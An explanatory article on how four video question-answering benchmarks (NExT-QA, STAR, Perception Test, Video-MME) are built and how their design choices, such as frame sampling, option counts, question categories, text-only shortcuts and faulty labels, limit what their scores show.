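# Video question-answering benchmarks: what NExT-QA, STAR, Perception Test and Video-MME measure, and how their design affects validity

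## What a video question-answering benchmark is and when its score is valid

A video question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of videos, questions and answers marked as correct, used to measure how well a model understands video. The model receives a video and a question, and its answer counts as correct if it agrees with the marked one. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Researchers use these scores to rank model designs and training methods and to find weak spots (Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues, *Perception Test*, 2023). Four such benchmarks, NExT-QA (2021), STAR (2021), Perception Test (2023) and Video-MME (2024), differ in almost every design choice, from the source of the videos to the number of answer options, and those choices affect how far a high score is evidence of understanding.

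### How a model takes one item

An item is one question about one video, with its answer options and the answer marked correct. One item on the *Video MME* page of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, uses a short news report on the history of Christmas decorations. The question is how many red socks are above the fireplace at the end. The options are 1, 4, 2 and 3, and the marked answer is option D, which is 3. The wrong options are usually called distractors.

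Most models receive a video as still frames, which software picks out, often at even intervals. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) followed each model's official settings, so one model got four frames of a video and another got 384. The model then gets the subtitles, if the test allows them, followed by the question, its options and an instruction to reply with only the letter of the best answer. A script, rather than a second model, compares that letter with the marked one. The number of frames can decide the outcome before any reasoning starts. If a model gets only four frames from the Christmas report, none of them may show the fireplace, and a wrong answer is then poor evidence about its ability to count socks.

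A model can answer a multiple-choice question without giving a letter. For one of their models, Pătrăucean and colleagues computed each option's likelihood under the model and took the most likely option as its answer. In *NExT-QA*, Xiao, Shang and colleagues (2021) joined each option to the question and trained models to score the correct pairing above the wrong ones.

The attraction of multiple choice is easy marking. NExT-QA also has an open-ended version, in which the model writes a short answer of its own, and there the marking is much harder. Xiao and colleagues used a measure that builds on Wu-Palmer similarity, which rates how close two words stand in a tree of word meanings:

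similarity = 2 × depth of the nearest shared ancestor / (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2)

In an example from the supplement to Xiao and colleagues' paper, the reference answer to a question about location is "beach". The answer "mountain" gets 72.73 points out of 100 and "outdoor" gets none, although a beach is outdoors and is not a mountain. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to pick a letter, and Pătrăucean and colleagues preferred them because they wanted unambiguous marking. However, Xiao and colleagues warned that a model may learn to tell correct options from incorrect ones without working out the answer, especially when the distractors are weak.

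### What can lie behind a correct answer

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The score expected from random guessing, called chance accuracy, is 1/k when each question has k options. Video-MME has four options per question, so random guessing would get about 675 of its 2,700 questions right, or 25%. Perception Test has three options, so its chance accuracy is 33%. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks therefore requires correcting for chance.

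Other correct answers come from a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. One Video-MME item is about why the Statue of Liberty is green, and the marked answer is that the copper is rusty. Many people could answer that without watching the video. Fu and colleagues required every question to depend on the video to keep such items out, but this one is still in the set.

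The standard check is a blind baseline, which is the accuracy of a model that gets the question and options but no video. Suppose a blind model answers 40 of 100 four-option questions correctly, where chance would give 25. The text alone then contains usable clues. If the same model gets 45 right with the video, the video has added only five correct answers, even though 45 is well above chance.

A benchmark's score can be invalid even if a blind model, which doesn't see the video, performs at chance. A blind model can only guess the number of red socks, but a single frame from the end of the video would be enough to count them. Whether using that frame is a shortcut depends on the ability that the benchmark's makers say they are measuring. It is a fair way to answer in a test of counting objects in a picture, but a shortcut in a test of following events over time.

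Training can also supply shortcuts, which is one reason to prefer zero-shot testing, in which the model has not trained on the benchmark's examples. In the opening rows of Hugging Face's listing of Perception Test items, the question "What is the person preparing?" appears for 21 videos. "A tea" is always one of the three options, while the others vary and include eggs, a salad and a sandwich. Each of these videos also has a question about an action "not related to making tea", so the correct answer is evidently tea every time. A model trained on a handful of these items could pick "a tea" without using the video.

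### Three claims a score may have to carry

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the ability the benchmark names. It depends on how the score is interpreted, because the same score can be good evidence that a model answers a certain set of questions, weaker evidence that it has the named ability, and even weaker evidence that it will do well on other videos.

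The model's accuracy shows almost directly that it answers these items, provided the marked answers are right, but some may be wrong. The task in one Video-MME item is to pick which of houses, stars, a castle and the moon is missing from Van Gogh's "Starry Sky", and the marked answer is the moon. A companion item dates the painting in the same video to 1889, which suggests that it is *The Starry Night*, which has a bright crescent moon in its upper right corner. If so, a model that looked carefully would lose the point.

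A score shows that a model has the named ability only if the model could not have relied on shortcuts and the items cover the ability reasonably well. A large number of items does not guarantee good coverage. Perception Test has 38,060 multiple-choice items but only 132 distinct questions, because it reuses the same questions across many videos. Its 733 counterfactual items, about what would have happened if something had been different, come from five questions. The many videos add variety, since the right answer can change from one to the next, but five questions are a narrow base for judging counterfactual reasoning in general.

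Success on other videos is the hardest of the three to establish. Pătrăucean and colleagues provide only a small training set for Perception Test and accept models trained on any outside data. They argue that improvement on the benchmark can then more reliably predict real-world performance. This is sensible, because a model has little chance to fit the quirks of footage it has not trained on, but the argument rests on the benchmark's design. Direct evidence would be a comparison between models' scores on Perception Test and their performance on unrelated footage. Most of the benchmark's videos show activities on a tabletop or in a living room or kitchen, and whether success there carries over to a street or a football match has to be tested.

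### Where the format came from

In several early datasets, programs wrote the questions. For MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, both from 2017, a program turns sentences describing short clips into questions and answers. Given "a man is skiing down a slope", it produces the question "Who is skiing down a slope?" and the answer "man". This makes large datasets cheap to build. By Xiao and colleagues' count, MSVD-QA has 50,505 questions on 1,970 clips, and MSRVTT-QA has 243,690 on 10,000. The clips last about 10 seconds in MSVD-QA and 15 seconds in MSRVTT-QA. In both datasets, the model chooses its answer from one fixed list used for every question.

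TGIF-QA, also from 2017, was an attempt at questions about time. It has 165,165 questions, some of them multiple choice, on 71,741 animated GIFs. But the GIFs last about three seconds each, and the questions follow simple templates and mostly concern one object that repeats an action or changes from one state to another.

Xiao and colleagues complained that these datasets rarely required more than recognising objects and actions. They were presenting their own dataset, which gave them a reason to criticise earlier ones, but the answers in MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA support their complaint. Every answer is a single word, which leaves little room to explain why somebody did something. The later ActivityNet-QA used videos of about three minutes, and Xiao and colleagues still found object interactions and causal relationships missing, even though people rather than programs wrote its questions.

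### The four benchmarks side by side

The figures below come from the benchmarks' own papers, including *STAR* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), except for the average length of a STAR clip, which comes from Fu and colleagues. The table lists *STAR* under 2021 because it first appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year.

| | NExT-QA | STAR | Perception Test | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
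| Video source | VidOR: everyday videos from Flickr | Charades: people acting out daily activities indoors | About 100 participants filming to the makers' scripts | YouTube |
| Videos | 5,440 | About 22,000 clips from 9,000 videos | 11,609, of which 10,361 have multiple-choice items | 900 |
| Multiple-choice items | 47,692 | About 60,000 | 38,060 | 2,700 |
| Average length | 44 s | 11.9 s per clip | 23 s | 1,017.9 s (about 17 min) |
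| How the questions arose | Students wrote them | A program filled templates from a structured description of each clip | The research team wrote them for each script | Researchers wrote three per video |
| Options per item | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Question categories | Causal, temporal, descriptive | Interaction, sequence, prediction, feasibility | Descriptive, explanatory, predictive, counterfactual; also four skill areas | 12 task types covering perception, reasoning and synopsis |
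| Test answers public? | Yes, for at least 5,553 items | Not stated in the paper | No | Yes |

Published figures for these benchmarks do not always agree. NExT-QA has 52,044 question-answer pairs, but its multiple-choice set has only 47,692 because Xiao and colleagues left out yes/no questions. Fu and colleagues give NExT-QA's average video length as 39.5 seconds because they count only the 1,000 test videos. They also label its annotation automatic, while Xiao and colleagues call it manual. Each label has some basis, because students wrote the questions and correct answers, a program picked the distractors from the answers to similar questions, and people then checked the result.

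The benchmarks differ most in video length. The average Video-MME video is about 85 times as long as the average STAR clip, so a fixed number of frames that samples a STAR clip densely will sample a Video-MME video very sparsely. Video-MME videos also vary widely in length, from 11 seconds to an hour.

The source of the footage limits the questions people can write about it. Xiao and colleagues, who made NExT-QA, and Fu and colleagues, who made Video-MME, had to use videos that people had already uploaded. For Perception Test, Pătrăucean and colleagues could commission the scenes they needed, such as someone pretending to pour water from an empty kettle, but the rooms and objects in their videos are less varied.

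The wording of the questions reflects how they were produced. A typical NExT-QA item is about why a boy picked up a present and moved to the sofa, with options such as "unwrap it" and "share with the girl". A STAR item from *star bench*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, follows a template: "What else is the person able to do with the food?" The options are to take it, put it down, hold it or tidy it up. Benchmarks don't define their categories in a common way, so two "prediction" scores can measure different things. Because the number of options differs, chance accuracy is 20% on NExT-QA and 33% on Perception Test.

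The benchmarks also differ in how much training data they provide. About 72% of NExT-QA's multiple-choice items are for training, as are roughly three quarters of STAR's. About a fifth of Perception Test's videos are for optional training, and Video-MME is only for evaluation. A score on NExT-QA or STAR may therefore come from a model trained on thousands of similar items, so it needs a note on whether the test was zero-shot.

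The benchmarks also differ in whether their answers are public. Anyone can read Video-MME's on its Hugging Face page. For NExT-QA, the evidence that answers are public comes from Hugging Face's *NExT-GQA (mirror)*, a copy of an extension that marks which part of each video justifies the answer. Its test file contains 5,553 questions with their answers. Perception Test's validation answers are also on Hugging Face, but Google DeepMind (2022) withheld the test answers, so only its own evaluation server can score that split. Public answers let outsiders find faulty items like the one about the moon, but they can also end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer from memory without using the video.

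## Causal, temporal, predictive and descriptive questions

All four benchmarks sort their questions into categories, and researchers often report a model's accuracy in each category as well as overall. A category name such as "causal" or "prediction" suggests an ability, but whether the score measures that ability depends on how the benchmark defines the category and what a model must do to answer its questions.

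### How each benchmark defines its categories

NExT-QA's questions are 48% causal, 29% temporal and 23% descriptive. Xiao and colleagues count A as explaining B only if A is a visible cause of B, so both events have to appear in the video. Three quarters of the causal questions are about why someone did something, and the rest are about how someone brought about a result. Temporal questions depend only on whether an action happens before, after or at the same time as another. Descriptive questions cover places, objects, numbers and main events. The multiple-choice version leaves out the yes/no questions, which are all descriptive, so causal questions make up slightly more than half of it and weigh most in its overall score.

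STAR has four categories of question. Interaction questions are about what a person did, and sequence questions are about what the person did before or after another action. The clips for both show the actions in full. For prediction questions, Wu and colleagues show the model only the first quarter of the action, and the model has to choose what the person will do next. Feasibility questions are about what the person is able to do in that situation, and the clip again leaves out some or all of the action in the answer.

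Perception Test has two sets of categories that cross each other. One consists of skill areas:

- memory, such as noticing what changed on a table while the camera looked away
- abstraction, such as counting events or spotting a pattern
- physics, such as judging collisions, containment and stability
- semantics, such as recognising actions and telling whether someone completed a task

The other set consists of kinds of reasoning: descriptive, explanatory, predictive and counterfactual. Pătrăucean and colleagues assigned each question exactly one kind of reasoning but let it count towards several skill areas. About 83% of the items are descriptive, 12% explanatory, 3% predictive and 2% counterfactual, so a model could fail every predictive item and lose little of its overall score. The 1,278 predictive items come from only seven distinct questions.

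*Lost in Adaptation* (2026), a paper on training video models, lists Video-MME's 12 task types: temporal perception, spatial perception, attribute perception, action recognition, object recognition, OCR problems (reading text on screen), counting problems, temporal reasoning, spatial reasoning, action reasoning, object reasoning and information synopsis. None is called causal or predictive, so Video-MME has no score that can be compared directly with NExT-QA's causal score or STAR's prediction score.

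### One word, several tasks

One NExT-QA question is why a toddler was crying at the end of a video. The answer is that he fell backwards. The video shows both the fall and the crying, and the model has to connect them.

A STAR prediction question has the form "What will the person do next with…?" The model doesn't see the whole action, so it needs some knowledge of what people usually do with the object, along with any hint of intention in the opening frames.

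In Perception Test's stability task, a person stacks objects, and the model has to predict whether they will stay up once the last one is in place. Pătrăucean and colleagues cut the test videos before the outcome. The answer depends on weight, shape and support, not on what the person wants. A model that has learned a lot about household habits could therefore do well on STAR's prediction questions and still be unable to predict whether a stack of cups will fall.

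People find the two kinds of prediction difficult too, though probably for different reasons. Pătrăucean and colleagues report that some human errors on Perception Test came from stacks whose stability was hard to judge from the camera's position. For STAR, Wu and colleagues had three crowd workers check each generated question for faults such as missing information. The workers accepted 78.5% of the prediction questions and 89.9% of the interaction questions, and the team removed the rest. Prediction questions probably failed more often because someone who has just picked up a towel might reasonably do several things with it.

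"Next" is also ambiguous. NExT-QA's temporal category includes questions about what someone did next, but the model is given the whole video, including the later action, so it doesn't have to forecast anything. *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering* (2026) nevertheless calls these "Future" questions and treats them as a test of strong causal reasoning, citing a rise from 19.8% to 27.1% on NExT-GQA. The score there depends on locating the relevant part of the video as well as on answering, so the improvement may come from finding the right moment more often.

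The label "counterfactual" covers an equally wide range of questions. In one Perception Test question, a person writes some letters, and the model has to give their order if the person had written them in reverse. The model only needs to read the letters and reverse the list. *InfluenceField* (Yang, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a ball knocks over a row of dominoes and the model is asked what would have happened without the middle one. It has to work out that the chain would break. *PhysVista* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, similarly distinguishes prediction, which a model can often do by extending the motion it has seen, from counterfactuals, which also require it to imagine a change and follow the consequences.

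The difference affects how to interpret a failure. Pătrăucean and colleagues found that the model Flamingo often chose the order in which the person actually wrote the letters. They concluded that it couldn't imagine the alternative. That may be right, but a model that is bad at reversing lists would make the same mistake.

### From a causal score to causal reasoning

Later papers often treat NExT-QA's categories as abilities. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), for example, describes the causal questions as "requiring deeper reasoning" and the descriptive ones as answerable from individual frames. The argument from a high causal score to the conclusion that a model reasons about causes needs at least four premises:

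1. Questions in the causal category are about causal relations between events in the video.
2. The model needs the video to answer them.
3. It needs to work out how the events are related, and can't answer just by recognising that one of them happened.
4. Working out the relation takes reasoning about causes, and knowing what usually happens isn't enough.

Causal questions are mostly about causal relations, but the category's boundary is unclear. In the toddler's video, a lady runs over and picks him up. The question of how she helped him is labelled causal, and its answer is "Pick toddler up". The question of how she reacted after he fell is labelled temporal, and its answer is "Ran to pick toddler up". Both answers describe the same response, which the fall caused. The students who wrote the questions chose each category from a menu, and here they seem to have chosen by the wording.

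Many "why" questions are also about aims rather than earlier causes. For the boy who took a present to the sofa, options such as "unwrap it" describe what he might do next. The video can't show his intention directly, so a viewer infers it from the later action. Explaining an action by its aim is valid, and Xiao and colleagues explicitly include intentions in the causal category. But inferring an aim is a different task from tracing a child's tears back to a fall, and a single causal score combines the two.

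Common sense can answer some "why" questions, which undermines the premise that the model needs the video. In one example from the supplement by Xiao and colleagues, the question is why a boy jumped onto a green disc. The options are to break it, to slide down a slope, a wide hole in the ground, to keep afloat, and for art. Another question about the same video mentions the boy on the disc "going down", so the answer is evidently to slide down a slope, which anyone who has seen a plastic sledge could guess without the video.

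Such items are common enough to affect the score. In *Large Language Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a large language model on NExT-QA's questions and answers without the videos. It scored 6.6 percentage points higher on causal questions than on descriptive ones, which they take as a sign that language models learn about causes from text. That is plausible, and knowing why people sit on sledges is knowing something about causes. But the score then measures what the model knew before the test rather than its understanding of the boy in the video.

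Other causal questions do require the video. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the question is why there are lines everywhere on the ground. The text-only model's answer was "man draws on ground", which is plausible. The correct answer is "plane take off", because the video shows a plane leaving tracks in the snow. The causal category includes both questions like this one and questions like the one about the sledge, and its average score doesn't separate them.

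A "before" question may not test whether the model understands the order of events, even when the model needs the video to answer it. Another question about the toddler's video is what the lady was doing before he fell. A single early frame could show the answer, that she was looking after a boy. If none of the other options appears in the video, the model can pick the right one by recognising the scene, without knowing whether it came before or after the fall. This undermines the temporal version of the third premise, that the model has to work out how events are related. Similarly, if the fall is the only option in a causal question that took place, the model can choose it without connecting it to the crying.

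Recognising an action is usually not enough to answer STAR's sequence questions, because one of the wrong options is normally something that also happened in the clip. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), the successor to Video-MME, defines some of its question types so that they depend on frame order. For example, a question about counting repeated actions should become unanswerable if the frames are shuffled.

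A prediction question is supposed to require more than knowing what usually happens, so it fails when the answer is simply the most usual next action. Suppose a clip stops as a person reaches for the handle of a closed refrigerator, and the options are to open it, wash it, throw it or sit on it. A model can choose "open" without working out what the person wants. Wu and colleagues knew that common pairings such as "wear clothes" could give answers away, so they kept only verbs and nouns that appear in several combinations, and used the most frequent answer in each category as a wrong option. As a result, always choosing the most frequent answer got only 12.9% of prediction questions right, about half of what random guessing would get. These measures stop a model from succeeding by giving the same popular answer every time, but it can still choose whatever people usually do with a refrigerator.

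Wu and colleagues describe the category as a test of "forecasting about plausible actions", and knowing people's habits is a legitimate part of forecasting. Relying on those habits becomes a shortcut if someone cites the score as evidence of causal reasoning. Better evidence for that claim would come from videos where the usual outcome doesn't happen, such as Perception Test's videos of people pouring from an empty kettle, where a model that relies on habit would expect the cup to fill.

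These cases show that some models that can't reason about causes would still get a high causal score. A model with a high score may be able to reason about causes, but showing that it can requires other evidence.

### What category scores can still show

If a model is tested on all the questions under the same conditions, a gap between its category scores can still indicate where it is weak, even if neither score is a pure measure of an ability. The numbers of answer options and frames are the same in both categories, so they can't explain the gap unless they affect one category more than the other. NExT-QA's original results were an attempt at this kind of diagnosis.

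The table gives accuracy in percent. The results for people and the 2021 models are for the validation questions and come from Xiao and colleagues. The 2023 results come from Ko and colleagues. All the models were trained on NExT-QA. Random guessing would score 20%.

| | Causal | Temporal | Descriptive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.4 | 88.4 |
| EVQA (2021 test) | 42.5 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
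| HCRN (2021 test) | 45.9 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 48.2 |
| HME (2021 test) | 46.2 | 48.2 | 58.3 | 48.7 |
| HGA (2021 test) | 46.3 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| SeViLA (2023) | 74.2 | 69.4 | 81.3 | 73.8 |
| LLaMA-VQA, largest version (2023) | 76.2 | 72.6 | 78.8 | 75.5 |

HGA, the best model in 2021, scored 13 points lower on causal questions than on descriptive ones. For people the difference was under three points, so the causal questions weren't much harder in themselves. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models were good at shallow description and weak at reasoning about causes and time. The video also helped much less with causal questions. A text-only model got 42.6% of them right, less than four points below HGA, but was about 15 points behind HGA on descriptive questions.

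HGA's accuracy varied across types of descriptive question. It answered 72.5% of location questions correctly but only 44.1% of counting questions, which is lower than its causal score. Its descriptive average was high largely because it could recognise places, so the counting score is a better guide than the average to what needs improving in HGA.

By 2023, the gap between causal and descriptive questions had shrunk to 2.6 points for the largest LLaMA-VQA, Ko and colleagues' own model. At least part of this progress came from better guesses about why people do things, since Ko and colleagues also found that larger language models improved fastest on causal questions when they had no video. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that models had overcome their weakness in causal reasoning. *Tool-Augmented Spatiotemporal Reasoning for Streamlining Video Question Answering Task* (2025) describes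 a system that uses separate software tools to examine a video and scored above 80% in all three categories. With scores this close together, NExT-QA's three broad categories can no longer reveal much about where such a system is weak.

STAR's categories have kept the same order of difficulty for longer. In 2021 the best model that Wu and colleagues tested, ClipBERT, scored 39.8% on interaction, 43.6% on sequence, 32.3% on prediction and 31.4% on feasibility. In Ko and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-VQA scored 66.2%, 67.9%, 57.2% and 52.7%. Prediction and feasibility were the hardest for both models, but the clips for those questions leave out part of the evidence, so even a perfect observer would probably lose points on them. Human scores for each category on the final questions would show how many points are lost this way.

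Category scores are most useful when the overall score hides changes within categories. In *Lost in Adaptation*, full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, raised one model's overall accuracy on Video-MME only from 54.1% to 54.3%. But its accuracy rose from 40.1% to 64.4% on temporal reasoning and fell from 60.2% to 54.8% on object recognition.

Even so, the rise doesn't show that the model became better at following time in videos. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, ran three models on 600 Video-MME questions, with the real videos and with a black screen. The videos added 38 to 46 percentage points on attribute perception but zero to nine on temporal reasoning, so those three models' temporal reasoning scores depended mostly on the text. The fine-tuned model would need the same check before anyone could credit its improvement to the video.

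Small categories also make scores less precise. *Video-as-Weights* (2026) counts only 54 Video-MME questions on spatial perception, against 354 on object recognition, so one more correct answer raises the spatial perception score by almost two points. In one result from *TACT-KV* (2026), a study of ways to reduce the memory a model uses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.8% on spatial perception, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The same model scored 74.3% on attribute perception, with a margin of about six. If the two errors are independent, the 9.5-point difference has a margin of about 13.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

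Video length can also distort comparisons between Video-MME's task types. Fu and colleagues report that short videos mainly have perception questions, while long videos have a higher share of reasoning questions. A model limited to a fixed number of frames may therefore score badly on reasoning only because it never received the relevant frame. Comparing task types only within short videos would reduce this problem but leave even fewer questions in each type.

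## Questions written by people: NExT-QA and Video-MME

For NExT-QA and Video-MME, people watched the videos and decided what to ask. The contents of each question category therefore depend partly on what those people noticed, how they phrased things and what they took for granted.

### How students wrote NExT-QA

Xiao and colleagues wanted videos of daily life in which people and objects interact, so they chose 6,000 of the longer and busier videos in VidOR, a research collection of footage from Flickr. Over one year, 100 undergraduates wrote the questions and answers in three rounds. They wrote the causal questions first, then the temporal ones, and finally the descriptive ones, which were the easiest. The rounds were separate because writing all three kinds at once had made it hard to control quality and set fair pay.

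One student wrote each question and another answered it. Before answering, the second student judged whether the question was good, and could fix or delete it. The second student is in much the same position as a model taking the test, so a question that makes sense only to its author should fail at this point. However, each question has only one reference answer, so the dataset doesn't show how often two careful viewers would disagree.

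The students were given suggested limits of 22 words per question and six per answer. Answers average 2.6 words, which makes marking easier but restricts explanations.

Students could also report videos that were hard to ask about, and Xiao and colleagues removed the ones they agreed were boring. They also deleted some questions with the answer "yes", to balance the yes/no questions, and a few counting questions with answers above twenty. After these cuts, 5,440 videos remained. Removing the boring videos saved effort, but it means NExT-QA barely tests how a model handles footage in which almost nothing happens, for example whether it would invent an event.

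### How researchers wrote Video-MME

Fu and colleagues first defined six domains based on what is popular on YouTube: knowledge, film and television, sports competition, artistic performance, life record and multilingual. They divided these into 30 classes, such as astronomy, esports and magic shows, and collected a total of 900 videos, with short, medium and long ones for each class.

Researchers with long experience of vision-language models wrote Video-MME's questions. The videos total 254 hours, and the researchers watched each one in full before going back over it to write the questions and options. People who study these models probably write harder questions than students would, but they may also focus on the weaknesses that models had in 2024.

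A second annotator then checked that each question was clear and answerable and that the options and the marked answer were reasonable. The team also sent back questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer from the text alone. Video-MME's reviewers could see the marked answer, whereas NExT-QA's second student had to produce one. It is easier to approve a plausible answer than to notice that you would have given a different one, so Video-MME's kind of review is more likely to let a wrong label through. Its reviewers approved the item about the moon missing from Van Gogh's painting.

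### "Manual" and "automatic" describe steps

Fu and colleagues label Video-MME manual and NExT-QA automatic, but "automatic" describes only one step in NExT-QA's construction.

| Step | NExT-QA | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the videos | Researchers, from an existing collection | Researchers, from YouTube |
| Writing the question | Students | Researchers |
| Writing the correct answer | Other students | The researchers who wrote the question |
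| Making the wrong options | Software retrieved them from answers to similar questions | The researchers who wrote the question |
| Checking the result | People checked every item and changed some options | A second annotator, with a language model to catch questions that don't need the video |

*Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) argues that models can easily exploit the wrong options that the software retrieved. Fu and colleagues compare only the multiple-choice part of each dataset, according to their caption, which may be why they gave the retrieval step so much weight. But their table also has a label for mixed methods, used for TGIF-QA, that would have suited NExT-QA better. Strictly speaking, Video-MME isn't wholly manual either, since a language model helped to screen its questions.

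The distinction matters because software and people introduce different faults. Software that borrows an answer from another video can pick one that is also true of this video, while a person can miss something on screen and mark the wrong answer. A single label for the whole benchmark doesn't show which of these faults to expect.

### What human writers gain and what they bring with them

The main advantage of human writers is that they can ask about anything they understand. One Video-MME question requires the model to combine on-screen text, "Day 1 is May 31, 2021", with a spoken reference to Yosemite National Park to work out a departure date. Another requires it to identify the cause of an injury that a man suffers about three and a half minutes into a video, 24 minutes before he reappears. A program could write such questions only if somebody had already recorded the relevant facts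 in a form it could use.

People also tend to ask about whatever stands out. Xiao and colleagues introduce their dataset with the video of the toddler who falls off a stone, and all five causal and temporal questions about that video either mention the fall or have it as their answer. A model that understood little besides the fall would do well on them.

Clusters of related questions also make a test less precise than its size suggests. NExT-QA's validation set has 4,996 multiple-choice questions on 570 videos, or almost nine per video, and a model that misunderstands a video may get several of them wrong for the same reason. Suppose that results on questions about the same video have a correlation of 0.1. The set then carries about as much information as

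4,996 / (1 + 7.8 × 0.1) ≈ 2,800

independent questions. With the same correlation, Video-MME's 2,700 questions, at three per video, would be worth 2,250. The two benchmarks would then be much closer in precision than the raw counts imply. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, allowed for this by resampling whole videos, rather than single questions, when they calculated margins of error.

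Human writers also repeat themselves. Most NExT-QA questions begin with "why did", "how did", "what did" or the same words in the present tense. Xiao and colleagues show in their supplement that the common words in the answers hardly differ between the training, validation and test sets. They present this as an advantage, because a model can learn what it needs from the training data. But a model can also learn which answers these students tended to give. That helps on the test set, where the same group of students wrote the answers, but much less on questions written by other people.

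The hardest habit for question writers to avoid is writing questions that can be answered with common sense. One NExT-QA question is why a man is moving his left hand up and down a guitar, and the marked answer is "strum guitar". The student who wrote the question described what the video showed, but the description gives the answer away. In Piercy and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered this question correctly without the video.

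Guessing from common sense can even work better than using the video. Another question is how a girl picks up food after it is cooked. The same model chose "with her hands" when it had the video, but chose the answer in the key, "use tongs", when it did not. Across the validation set, it scored 40.3% without any video, about twice what random guessing would get.

*Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024), a study of how video models pick among options, links this weakness to NExT-QA's manual annotation. Manual writing is probably only part of the cause, since a question is easy to guess only if the wrong options are less plausible than the right one, and software chose the wrong options. The wording of some of the students' questions doesn't hint at the answer. For example, the options for "What is the dog doing" include "swimming", which is the marked answer, and "playing with a ball".

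### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The best available count of faulty labels in Video-MME comes from AI judges. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks, usually by sampling 300 questions from each. On Video-MME, 58 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers differed from the answer key. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 32 frames from each video, the marked answer and Gemini's reasoning to judge the cause of each disagreement. After Song and colleagues excluded disputed and unreliable verdicts, 42 disagreements remained. Claude attributed seven of these (16.7%) to annotation errors, compared with one of 47 on Perception Test.

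Seven faults in 300 questions would be about 2%. That figure could be too low, because the audit examined only questions where Gemini's answer differed from the key and so missed any wrong labels that matched Gemini's answers. It could also be too high, because 32 frames from a video of average length are about half a minute apart, and the judge may have marked some correct labels as wrong when the frames missed the moments that justified them. The sample is also small, and seven out of 42 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 31%.

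In their text, Song and colleagues attribute 5% of all failures to labels, but the pooled share is 21.4% in the table that contains the Video-MME result. This discrepancy adds to the doubt about the seven cases, so they are best treated as a list for people to check against the full videos.

That table has no row for NExT-QA, so the evidence for it is less direct. In Xiao and colleagues' test, people got 11.6% of the validation questions wrong. These errors include both people's own mistakes and faults in the questions, which are hard to separate. The share of faulty labels could also be higher than 11.6%, because a person guessing from common sense can choose the same wrong answer as the label.

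Some of the example items in Xiao and colleagues' paper look ambiguous. One is about why a woman bent down and ran towards a baby, and its options include "entertain the baby" and "for fun". Another is about why a leopard keeps jumping, with "excited" and "to catch the toy" among the options. In both cases, the two options could easily both be true. "Why" questions are especially prone to this, because an action can have both a purpose and a mood behind it. Xiao and colleagues' software discarded options that resembled the correct answer too closely, but "excited" and "to catch the toy" share no words, so this check was unlikely to help. The final check by people should have caught these items.

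These ambiguities matter more as scores rise. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 86.7% on NExT-QA's validation set in Piercy and colleagues' tests, less than two points below the human result. Further improvement may come partly from guessing which of two defensible answers the annotators preferred.

A full relabelling by people, who can watch the whole video, would settle the matter. The audits described here include no published relabelling of either benchmark, but Piercy and colleagues commissioned one for LVBench, a separate benchmark of long videos. Thirty-four annotators reviewed all 1,549 questions. They wrote their own answers and noted where in the video the evidence was before they saw the existing key. This procedure avoids the weakness in Video-MME's review. They found 19 questions unanswerable and changed the key for 313 of the other 1,530 (20.5%).

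That percentage overstates the problem. In 219 of the 313 cases, the annotators rewrote the text of the correct option, and some of those changes may have been refinements. In the other 94 cases, about 6% of the items, they decided that a different existing option was correct. Other items had flaws that no viewer could overcome. In one, two options read "RACE TO RESCUE", but the key accepted only one.

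The corrections also changed which system scored higher. On the 1,530 answerable questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 84.1% to 84.9%, while Gaia, a system that searches a video in several steps, rose from 82.2% to 86.3%. Piercy and colleagues don't treat this as evidence about which system is better. But it shows that a two-point lead can depend on faulty labels, and there is no reason to think that Video-MME or NExT-QA avoids this problem.

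Program-generated questions also seem to have faulty answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that people write less reliable questions than programs do. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022), which used program-generated questions, had crowd workers watch the videos and check a sample of answers. The majority accepted 84.4% of them, which implies that about 15.6% were faulty. This figure can't be compared directly with the human score on NExT-QA, because the crowd workers judged a single given answer, while the people tested on NExT-QA chose among five.

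### What the footage leaves out

Even with perfect labels, a score applies most directly to the kind of footage in the test. NExT-QA's videos mostly show family time, children playing, social gatherings, outdoor activities, pets and musical performances. A model that has learned what toddlers and dogs tend to do has an advantage on these videos, but it may be no better than other models at following factory work, where the actions are unfamiliar and the reasons for them are technical.

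Video-MME covers many more subjects, but its list of subjects is based on what is popular on YouTube, which favours videos made for an audience. Such videos often have narration, captions and editing that direct attention to what matters, which security footage and home videos rarely have. Fu and colleagues found that subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on long sports videos from 58.3% to 77.5%, presumably because commentators describe the play.

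The source of the videos also affects which shortcuts a model can use. Popular videos often deal with famous people, places and works of art, so the answer may be in the model's training text, as with the question about the Statue of Liberty. But hardly anyone has written about a particular toddler in a Flickr video, so a model without the video has to rely on general knowledge of how people behave, which is less certain but applies to far more questions.

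The mix of videos can affect the overall score. Using frames alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% overall, but 78.8% on artistic performance and 68.6% on sports. For someone who wants to analyse sports footage, the sports score is therefore a better starting point than the overall score, although harder questions, rather than harder footage, may explain part of the gap.

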